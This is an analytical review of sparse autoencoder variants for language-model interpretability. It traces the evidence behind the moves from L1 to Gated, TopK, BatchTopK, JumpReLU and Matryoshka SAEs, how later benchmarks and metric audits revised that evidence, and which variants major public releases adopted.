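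The case for TopK over Gated SAEs rests mostly on downstream loss, the model's prediction loss when SAE reconstructions replace the model's activations. The two variants had similar reconstruction error at 32,768 latents, but TopK had better downstream loss at 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK performed best overall. However, they knew TopK much better than Gated SAEs from their extensive early tests, and they tested Gated SAEs on a grid of 15 settings.

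The JumpReLU paper used a much larger language model, Gemma 2 9B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at nine places in the model, each on 8 billion tokens. They compared JumpReLU with TopK and with two versions of the Gated design, one of which used a modified penalty that made resampling unnecessary. They didn't include L1 SAEs, so their results aren't direct evidence against the L1 penalty. They also left out ProLU because OpenAI had already found it worse than Gated and TopK.

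The team mainly measured the raw increase in the model's prediction loss, which avoids the problem with the zero baseline. JumpReLU did better than Gated throughout, and at least as well as TopK. The team called it a "mild improvement" over existing methods and added that it takes less compute to train, since it needs neither an auxiliary loss nor TopK's partial sorting of the latents.

JumpReLU's lead over TopK is small enough that different tuning could have changed it. The team used the same learning rate, 0.00007, for every variant, which may not have suited them all equally well. They also searched for a good bandwidth for JumpReLU and used an optimizer setting that had slightly improved JumpReLU in an earlier test. In the original Gated design, about 40% of the latents at layer 20 were dead. The modified version had few dead latents but a similar trade-off between fidelity and L0, so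 dead latents probably don't explain JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs.

The first evidence for BatchTopK came from a single sweep in July 2024. Its developers compared it only with TopK, and only on GPT-2 small, and they warned that the improvement might be a fluke or specific to their set-up. They encouraged others to check the result and suggested comparing BatchTopK with Gated and JumpReLU SAEs in future work.

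By December, Bussmann and colleagues had added JumpReLU to their comparison, along with a second language model, Gemma 2 2B. Their SAEs had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small and 16,384 on Gemma, far fewer than DeepMind's. They trained each one on a billion tokens, an eighth of what DeepMind had used. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models.

The comparison with JumpReLU was closer and used only six pairs of SAEs, at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 on each model. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error in all six, but on Gemma, JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less at 32 and 64. For those two pairs, the better variant depends on the proxy metric. The two metrics can disagree because reconstruction error weights errors in all directions equally, while errors in some directions affect the model's predictions much more than others.

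Bussmann and colleagues adjusted JumpReLU's penalty to match the L0 of the other SAEs but kept the bandwidth at 0.001, DeepMind's default. DeepMind had found that this value transfers well between models if one first scales the activations to a standard size. The team used a learning rate of 0.0003, the same as for TopK and BatchTopK in July and more than four times DeepMind's rate for JumpReLU. JumpReLU may therefore have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, as TopK may have been in DeepMind's.

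Random variation between runs is a bigger concern here than in the comparison with L1 SAEs, because the differences are smaller and there are few pairs to average over for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Neither paper gives readers a way to judge whether a second run would have reversed a close result.

Bussmann and colleagues put more weight on convenience, since BatchTopK users can set L0 directly. But an appendix to the JumpReLU paper had already described an alternative to the standard JumpReLU loss that penalizes the gap between the actual L0 and a chosen target, and SAEs trained with it on Gemma 2 9B ended up close to their targets. BatchTopK's advantage therefore depended partly on which loss a user's trainer offered.

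A researcher who had read all of this could reasonably have picked any of the new variants. The choice among them could therefore easily have depended on code, ease of tuning and released weights, even for someone who had left the L1 design because of the evidence.

### Whether the new variants learned better features

Lower reconstruction error is useful only if the features also help people understand the model. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, notes that most work on improving SAEs measured only reconstruction at a given sparsity. The papers on Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also included some more direct tests of whether the features help people understand the model.

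Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a small blinded study of Gated and L1 SAEs. Raters looked at text examples on which a latent fired and judged whether the latent had a clear meaning, without knowing which SAE it came from. They rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. All the raters were co-authors or their colleagues, so they had experience with SAE features but also some stake in the result.

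The team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), and a test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06. This is weak evidence for a small improvement, and the paper sensibly concludes that the two designs are similarly interpretable.

The results also differed by site. Gated latents scored 0.40 higher on MLP outputs (p = 0.003), but the difference was only 0.05 on attention outputs and −0.07 on the residual stream. If the MLP result is real, Gated SAEs may help only at some sites. But the team split the data by site, layer and rater, and one striking result among many splits may be due to chance.

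Gao and colleagues used automatic tests instead of human raters. One used 61 classification tasks, such as detecting the sentiment or language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. TopK SAEs generally did better than L1 SAEs. The team warned that the measure is noisy and assumes researchers already know which features a good SAE should contain.

In another test, the researchers used Neuron to Graph, a program that describes a latent by the short word patterns that activate it. The program takes a text that activates the latent, cuts it to the shortest ending that still does so, and checks which of the remaining tokens can be replaced. The researchers then measured recall, the share of the latent's activations that the patterns catch, and precision, the share of pattern matches on which the latent activates. At a similar L0, TopK SAEs had more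 than 1.5 times the recall of L1 SAEs and over 90% of their precision.

That is a substantial difference, and probably the best evidence in these papers that a new variant improved the features themselves. The team attributes it to TopK removing weak, spurious activations that don't fit the latent's main pattern. However, the program can describe only simple patterns, so the test provides little evidence about latents with more abstract meanings. Both results are comparisons with L1 SAEs, so they don't show whether TopK features are any better than Gated ones.

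To evaluate JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 human ratings, 135 each for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, and found similar results for all three. The raters saw five latents from each of 81 SAEs, which the team had picked for having an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. Bussmann and colleagues later objected that choosing the nearest available SAE meant comparing some SAEs with quite different L0 values.

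The DeepMind team also had a language model, Gemini Flash, write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per SAE and then use that explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire. On average, the predictions matched the latents' actual activations slightly better for JumpReLU than for Gated, but the match varied far more among latents of the same variant than between the variants' averages. The model made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so a good match doesn't show that an explanation holds for new text.

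TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of all tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be hard to interpret. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Anthropic had found the same for TopK in June 2024, when it compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard ones. This is a useful outside check because Anthropic was testing other laboratories' designs, but Anthropic's *circuits updates june 2024* (2024) asks readers to treat its contents like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

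These latents make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 in an SAE with 131,000 latents. But they are active so often that an SAE with 75 of them would have at least 7 or 8 active on an average token. If its L0 were 100, they would make up at least 7% of the active latents a person had to interpret.

The rating studies were very unlikely to detect this problem, because a random sample of 135 JumpReLU latents would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the very frequent kind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, later made a similar criticism of automated scores that average over randomly chosen latents, because such scores barely penalize an SAE for having frequent latents that nobody can interpret. They explored weighting each latent by how often it fires.

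The frequently active latents may explain why JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct better than Gated SAEs. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested changing the loss to discourage these latents, but warned that this might bring JumpReLU's results closer to those of Gated SAEs. They thought it plausible that Gated SAEs already reconstruct about as well as an SAE without such latents can. If so, ranking the two variants by reconstruction alone would favor JumpReLU because of latents that make it harder to interpret.

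Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret BatchTopK's latents. They expected the latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two designs are so similar.

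## What later benchmarks found when they compared the variants

The comparisons published in 2024 each covered at most four designs. Later benchmarks put more variants through the same tests and found few clear differences among the ones researchers had adopted in 2024. Several benchmarks favoured Matryoshka SAEs, which hardly anyone could have used that year. The benchmarks also showed that changing the training code or the metric can reverse a ranking.

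### Seven variants on eight tests

A team led by Karvonen and Can Rager released a first version of *SAEBench* on 10 December 2024 and a fuller one in March 2025. They trained only ReLU and TopK SAEs for the first version. They also scored the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, but warned that these had been trained on different data and for much longer.

For the March version, they trained over 200 SAEs of seven variants: ReLU with L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka (built on the BatchTopK rule) and P-anneal, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640. Each trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M.

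The eight tests include loss recovered and automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The other six need more explanation:

- Sparse probing, like OpenAI's classification tasks, measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a label, such as a person's profession.
- Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays silent because a more specific latent has taken over its job. A latent for "starts with S" might fire on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. This makes the SAE sparser and the general latent misleading.
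- RAVEL edits latents to change one fact and checks that related facts survive. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still believing that Parisians speak French.
- Unlearning suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks that the model keeps its other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender. It sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
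- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

The table gives the rankings from *SAEBench* for the largest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal, ReLU, from best to worst |
| Automated interpretability | ReLU not clearly behind the newer variants |
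| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka best or nearly best at usual L0 values; ReLU best overall, at L0 above 200 |
| Feature absorption | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Unlearning | ReLU comparable to the newer variants |
| SCR | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| TPP | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |

Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU usually fall between Matryoshka and ReLU. The team said the variants built to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on these tests. Even for loss recovered, most of the differences between them became small once L0 passed 100, and only P-anneal and ReLU were still clearly worse.

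Variants that scored better on one test often didn't score better on another. For example, Gated SAEs beat P-anneal on loss recovered, but P-anneal consistently had less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven on loss recovered and led on five other tests, as one would expect if reconstruction is a poor guide to feature quality.

The team put the lead of Matryoshka SAEs at 30–40% on SCR and absorption. They attribute it to the nested design, which forces the smallest group of latents to keep the general concepts that a wide dictionary tends to split into many narrow ones. Consistent with this, absorption got worse with width for every variant, but only slightly for Matryoshka. The lead shrank in smaller dictionaries, often disappeared at L0 above 200, and didn't appear at all on SCR for Pythia-160M. The team suspects that this smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly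 for the test to work.

### What the comparison owed to its code

Karvonen and Rager adapted the training code for all seven variants from dictionary_learning, so the benchmark compares these implementations as well as the designs. They used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for every variant, which may again have disadvantaged JumpReLU.

The benchmark's SAEs date from January 2025, and it is unclear whether they were trained with all the fixes that the library's maintainers made to its trainers before the February release.

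One ranking did change because of the trainer. In December 2024, the *SAEBench* team found that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and concluded that the field had made absorption significantly worse by adopting the new variants. The team then replaced its ReLU recipe, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, with one Anthropic published in April 2024. With the new recipe, ReLU had the most absorption of any variant. According to the *SAEBench* release page, the earlier result probably came from the large number of dead latents in the first ReLU SAEs.

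Both rounds used the same activation rule and the same kind of penalty. In December, readers had a reasonable case for staying with ReLU, but by March the results of the same test were a reason to switch. The other variants have not had a comparable second round, so nobody knows whether better trainers would change their results as much.

Later work on the same trained SAEs can't settle this. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) proposed an interpretability test that takes less compute and compares a latent's activations on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. It tested 36 public SAEs of six variants, leaving out Matryoshka, and found TopK and P-anneal the most interpretable. But it took the SAEs from the existing benchmark and chose the weight of one term in its score to match that benchmark's interpretability results. A fault in one of the original trainers would therefore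 affect both rankings.

The benchmark's authors also had ties to what they were testing. Karvonen and Samuel Marks develop dictionary_learning, and three of their co-authors, Bloom, Tigges and Chanin, maintain SAELens. Karvonen and Nanda also co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, so the best-performing variant was partly their own. Karvonen, Rager and Marks had also helped to invent P-anneal and reported its weak results, so there is little sign of favouritism. It would still be useful for an independent team to check the Matryoshka result with its own training code.

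### Tests on data with known features

There is no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from features they chose. They published the benchmark in February 2026 as an extension of SAELens.

The standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. About two thirds belong to trees in which a feature can fire only when its more general parent does, and siblings never fire together. Some features are far more common than others, and an average input contains 34 features. The SAEs deliberately have only 4,096 latents, because the authors assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

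Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which the 2024 papers had not done. The results varied so little between seeds that, for most variants, the spread is not visible in their plots.

Two scores measured the latents themselves. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, so it measures whether the dictionary contains the right directions. The F1 score measures whether a latent fires only when its feature is present, and penalizes both false alarms and misses.

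| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Highest F1, peaking at about 0.88, and highest MCC, despite poor reconstruction |
| BatchTopK | Below Matryoshka on both peaks |
| JumpReLU | Almost the same F1 as BatchTopK at L0 values of 20 and 25, with similar MCC and reconstruction |
| ReLU with L1 | Below Matryoshka on both peaks, but highest MCC when the strength of each feature varies greatly |

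A simple supervised classifier, trained to detect each feature from the activations, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the features, and every sparse autoencoder variant missed some of it.

These results agree with the earlier benchmark about Matryoshka, which is significant because the team used different training code and knew the right answers. They also agree that there is little to choose between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how common, correlated or hierarchical the features of a real language model are. Matryoshka SAEs suit data with a hierarchy, and the authors built one into the data. (The lead did survive when they changed the hierarchy's depth and several other properties.)

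The paper also introduced a controller that lets users choose L0 directly for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. It raises the penalty when L0 is above the target and lowers it when L0 is below. The alternative loss in the JumpReLU paper had already let users choose L0 directly for JumpReLU SAEs.

### A contradictory result for TopK

Another February 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, reached very different conclusions. They first built a simpler artificial dataset, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the dataset's true values.

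When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, even though all three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

The team then ran the same four variants on SynthSAEBench data. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest learned one.

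| Variant | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came first in one paper and last in the other on the same artificial data. The two papers' results on TopK don't directly conflict, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train any plain TopK SAEs. SAELens has a TopK trainer, so a lack of code doesn't explain the omission.

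Part of the difference could come from sparsity. An L0 of 100 is about three times the true number of active features and far outside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. But Matryoshka also came last at an L0 of 20, which is inside that range.

The scores differ too, and the SAEs probably had different widths. If the recovery score averages over all 16,384 true features, an SAE with 4,096 latents couldn't get far above 0.5, because each latent would have to match four features on average, and a direction midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. TopK's score of 0.825 therefore means that either its SAE was much wider or the average covers only some of the features. Either way, it isn't comparable with the MCC values in the other paper.

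The training settings also differed. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their simpler dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted theirs to the benchmark, and gave JumpReLU a bandwidth of 1.0, a thousand times DeepMind's default. They also found that BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had many nearly dead latents at low L0, and wrote a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs that partly fixed this. They used SAELens. Korznikov and colleagues name dictionary_learning for their experiments on real language models, but don't say what code they used for the artificial data.

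The reconstruction scores suggest that training is the main cause. A well-trained BatchTopK SAE should reconstruct at least about as well as a TopK one, as it did in Bussmann and colleagues' tests. Here it explained 10 percentage points less of the variance at an L0 of 20, which looks more like a training failure than a limit of the design. Running both sets of trainers with both sets of settings would test this, but neither paper does so.

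Korznikov and colleagues instead think TopK succeeds because its hard limit on active features per input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Their simplest dataset also suits TopK, because each input usually has about 15 to 25 active features, so a fixed number is nearly correct. If TopK does better only because it is less sensitive to unsuitable settings than the other variants, that would still be an advantage for people who use a library's defaults.

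The team considers the result an artefact of artificial data, because TopK showed no special advantage on a real language model. But this conclusion relies on the standard metrics, and the team argues in the rest of the paper that those metrics can't detect whether an SAE has learned true features.

### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were restricted in what they could learn. In one version they fixed the decoder at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. If a metric measures learned features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher on it than all three.

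The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds at an L0 of 160, were much closer than that:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, better of two initializations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, better of two initializations | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

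On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

The soft-frozen version is only loosely random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with a truly fixed decoder or encoder did much worse on explained variance and clearly worse on RAVEL. Across the two language models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons and significantly higher sparse probing scores in 21, so training does improve SAEs on these metrics.

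The small gap in sparse probing is the more serious problem for ranking variants. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match a label such as "nurse" by chance, whatever the SAE has learned. If replacing the decoder with random directions lowers the sparse probing score by only 0.03, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between TopK and JumpReLU is very weak evidence about which has better features.

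The same experiments include a rare comparison of BatchTopK and JumpReLU on real language models with repeated runs. The two methods had the same explained variance to three decimal places at all three layers tested, two in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3 8B.

### An audit of the metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examines how far the benchmark's scores can be trusted. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and SynthSAEBench and helps maintain SAELens. The audit's negative findings are more credible because it partly criticizes Chanin's own work, but it is less independent because it uses SynthSAEBench to decide which metrics are valid.

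The first check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any difference between the scores is noise from the test. If a score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, two SAEs scored once each need to differ by about 2.78 × s√2, or 3.9s, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

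| Metric | Average score | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sae-probes is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The developers added it after publishing the benchmark, so it did not affect the original rankings.

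SCR and TPP failed more basic checks. With 500 latents set to zero, both scores fell during training, when they should have risen. At its standard setting of ten latents, SCR also fell during training for two BatchTopK SAEs. On artificial data, TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents, but it turned negative at 50 and reached −0.64 at 500. SCR also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric to evaluate SAEs.

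This removes two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs had won. The original rankings used 20 latents for SCR and TPP, which falls between a setting where SCR tracked the truth fairly well and one where it was misleading. Matryoshka SAEs still win on RAVEL and absorption, and have at best a slight lead in sparse probing. RAVEL passed the checks that Chanin could apply to it. The audit excluded absorption because that metric diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring general quality.

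Some of the metrics that passed also don't test the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had the wrong direction, which made its reconstructions useless. Scores on automated interpretability and both forms of sparse probing barely changed, because they depend only on when latents fire. The RAVEL score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. A variant with a good encoder and a poor decoder could therefore score very well on several standard tests.

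Another experiment looked at the small differences that researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three seeds for each, and tracked them through training. Of 34 metrics, counting each setting separately, only seven reliably distinguished the four designs: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and the disentanglement score from RAVEL. On several others, a different design scored best for each of the three seeds.

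The metrics' rankings were also barely correlated when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for a set that included both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, but only 0.08 among the four Matryoshka designs.

The early papers compared variants on reconstruction error, which researchers can measure most reliably. It can distinguish even similar SAEs, while most tests closer to interpretability can confirm only large differences. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption may be large enough to confirm, but the differences between TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs on most of these tests are probably too small, especially since the original benchmark trained only one SAE per setting.

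### Latents that matter more than others

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang re-examined the SAEBench suite, other public SAEs, and many SAEs they had trained themselves. Like Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, they objected to interpretability scores that weight every latent equally.

A latent's dominance is its activation divided by the sum of all latents' activations on the same input. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an average input. In some SAEs, they accounted for over 30%.

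The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to point in nearly the same direction as another latent. DeepMind's concern about frequently active latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs therefore also applies to the benchmark's own SAEs.

Dominance also tended to increase as L0 fell. For GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found this pattern in 17 of 18 combinations of variant and width. They ask whether a stricter sparsity limit splits activations into finer concepts or concentrates them in a few overused latents. If it concentrates them, the lead that BatchTopK and TopK had in reconstruction is least useful at the low L0 values where it was clearest.

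The problem is so widespread that it doesn't obviously favour any one of the older variants. It mainly means that automated interpretability scores deserve less weight, including the similar scores that several papers used to claim a new variant was as interpretable as the alternatives.

### What researchers knew when they switched

| Variant | What the evidence supports in late 2026 | What researchers knew by early December 2024 |
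|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Worst reconstruction and most absorption; competitive in sparse probing at high L0 | Worse reconstruction than the newer variants |
| Gated | Better than L1; slightly behind TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU in reconstruction at low L0 | Better than L1, with similar interpretability |
| TopK | Better than L1; far ahead in one team's artificial tests, which others have not confirmed | Better reconstruction than L1, and better scores on some tests of features |
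| JumpReLU | About equal to BatchTopK | Equal to or slightly better than TopK in its inventors' tests |
| BatchTopK | Best reconstruction at low L0 in one benchmark; otherwise about equal to JumpReLU | Slightly better reconstruction than TopK |
| Matryoshka | Least absorption and best RAVEL scores in one benchmark; first or last on artificial data, depending on the team | Not yet announced |

The reason for leaving the L1 design was known by the summer of 2024 and has held up well. Later tests found that the design also did poorly on absorption and RAVEL. Researchers who left L1 early had good evidence for doing so, and library maintainers who dropped or neglected L1 trainers were following that evidence.

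In 2024 there was no evidence for choosing one replacement over another, and there is still little. SAELens added its JumpReLU trainer five weeks before the first version of SAEBench came out and its TopK trainer three weeks before, and that version did not compare the two like for like. The March 2025 version did, and the two were hard to tell apart on most tests.

Matryoshka SAEs are a cleaner test of whether evidence drives adoption. Their inventors announced them in a forum post on 19 December 2024, and three months later they led on most tests in the field's main benchmark. The doubts about SCR and TPP came only in 2026. If researchers followed comparative evidence, they should have moved towards Matryoshka SAEs during 2025, at least for work that depends more on clean features than on accurate reconstruction.

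## Which variants researchers trained, released and recommended

Matryoshka SAEs gained one major user in 2025, when Google DeepMind combined Matryoshka training with JumpReLU in its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). In 2026, two teams at Alibaba presented large sets of SAEs for the company's Qwen models, one using TopK and the other JumpReLU, and neither described any Matryoshka training. The benchmark results may have persuaded DeepMind, but they didn't start a general move to Matryoshka SAEs.

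### Large public releases

The choice of variant is best documented for large releases, because their makers usually publish a report on the training. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

Two months later, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of them transcoders. The team trained them all with TopK, then replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, which turned them into JumpReLU SAEs. In January 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models. It said in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* that it had started from the L1 recipe Anthropic published in April 2024.

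*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models at two settings each, for a total of 544 TopK SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues used JumpReLU for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and promised to release the weights within months.

| Release | Date | Language models | Variant trained |
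|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By July 2024 | GPT-2 small | TopK |
| EleutherAI | Unknown | Llama 3 8B, Pythia-160M | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Probably ReLU with L1 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training |
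| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | JumpReLU |

OpenAI, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the Llama Scope team used their own training code. At least five of these eight choices therefore can't be explained by the trainers in SAELens or dictionary_learning.

None of the eight used Gated or BatchTopK SAEs. The absence of BatchTopK partly fits the idea that ease of tuning matters less to teams with a lot of compute. But the Qwen team presumably had plenty of compute too, and it chose TopK, which is as easy to tune as BatchTopK.

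### Why a count of SAEs would mislead

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers trained each variant. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, has a tag for SAEs trained with SAELens, but counting the SAEs there by variant would overstate the use of JumpReLU, because SAELens saves BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. The Llama Scope SAEs would also count as JumpReLU if they were classified by the activation function they use when run.

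Counting papers by activation function causes similar confusion. In their table of SAE designs, Shu and colleagues list JumpReLU as the activation function of the Gated SAE. This is correct for the usual Gated design, but a count based on it would include every Gated SAE under JumpReLU.

The same table gives a rough idea of which activation functions people built on. Of the eight designs in it that reuse an existing function, four use TopK, three use ReLU and one uses JumpReLU. But these are new designs, and researchers who only apply SAEs may choose differently from those who invent them.

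The number of SAEs is also a poor measure of how many times researchers chose a variant. Gemma Scope contains nearly four times as many SAEs as Qwen-Scope, but each release reflects one team's choice of variant.

Records of library use have the opposite problem, because they include people who didn't choose which SAE variant to train. In the model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google tells users to load the SAEs through SAELens. Someone who does so adds to the library's downloads, and may cite it in a paper, without training an SAE.

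Any estimate of Gemma Scope's effect on the literature is a guess without a count that separates papers whose authors trained their own SAEs from papers that used downloaded ones. Such a count could also show whether JumpReLU was already common before SAELens could train it.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post from a team that added code to SAELens, reports that most practitioners don't use JumpReLU, because BatchTopK is much easier to train. This is the impression of somebody who trains SAEs and talks to others who do, but it is the best evidence available. The post appeared sometime between August and October 2025, when SAELens and dictionary_learning had both offered JumpReLU trainers for at least six months.

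If that impression is right, having a trainer in both main libraries was not enough to make a variant popular among people who trained their own SAEs. Anyone who downloaded Gemma Scope was still using JumpReLU, though. This pattern is consistent with both released weights and ease of tuning influencing which variants researchers used.

### The reasons that teams gave

Goodfire gave the clearest reasons for staying with an older design. In September 2024 it released a chat interface that let people adjust the features of Llama 3 8B. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that Goodfire chose ReLU with an L1 penalty because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have some very frequently active latents. Investigating the problem would have delayed the product considerably, so Goodfire put "simplicity & velocity" first. It tuned the penalty weight and copied its other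 settings from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe.

Missing code probably doesn't explain Goodfire's choice. OpenAI's TopK trainer had been public for more than two months, and a company that could train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model could have adapted it. Goodfire had also noticed a weakness that DeepMind itself had reported and that the reconstruction-sparsity comparisons didn't show. Its decision was reasonable given the evidence, because its users would be looking at individual features.

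He, Shu and colleagues chose TopK for Llama Scope partly because, in their own tests, switching from L1 to TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstruction. They also liked being able to fix L0 in advance and watch the error fall during training. After training, they converted the SAEs to use a threshold, so that a latent would no longer stay inactive merely because others were more active. The number of active latents in the released SAEs therefore varies by input.

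One researcher who had trained Gated SAEs on Gemma 2B said they would choose TopK for a new project "for convenience".

Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind said they chose JumpReLU because it had been shown to be a "slight Pareto improvement", meaning that it reconstructed slightly better at the same sparsity, and because the number of active latents could vary. The evidence for the improvement was their own team's comparison from the previous month.

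McDougall and colleagues used the same phrase in their 2025 release, Gemma Scope 2, and He, Wang and colleagues used it in their 2026 release, citing Gemma Scope as the source. By then, other comparisons had found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. He, Wang and colleagues say only that JumpReLU improves on Gated and TopK, although they cite the BatchTopK paper elsewhere. They also say that Gemma Scope had worked well in practice.

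This looks more like following a precedent than weighing the evidence. He, Wang and colleagues even kept DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001. Following a precedent is sensible when the variants are nearly equal, since a recipe that worked on hundreds of sites in three models is unlikely to fail badly on a fourth. But it means a narrow result from July 2024 was still influencing large training runs two years later.

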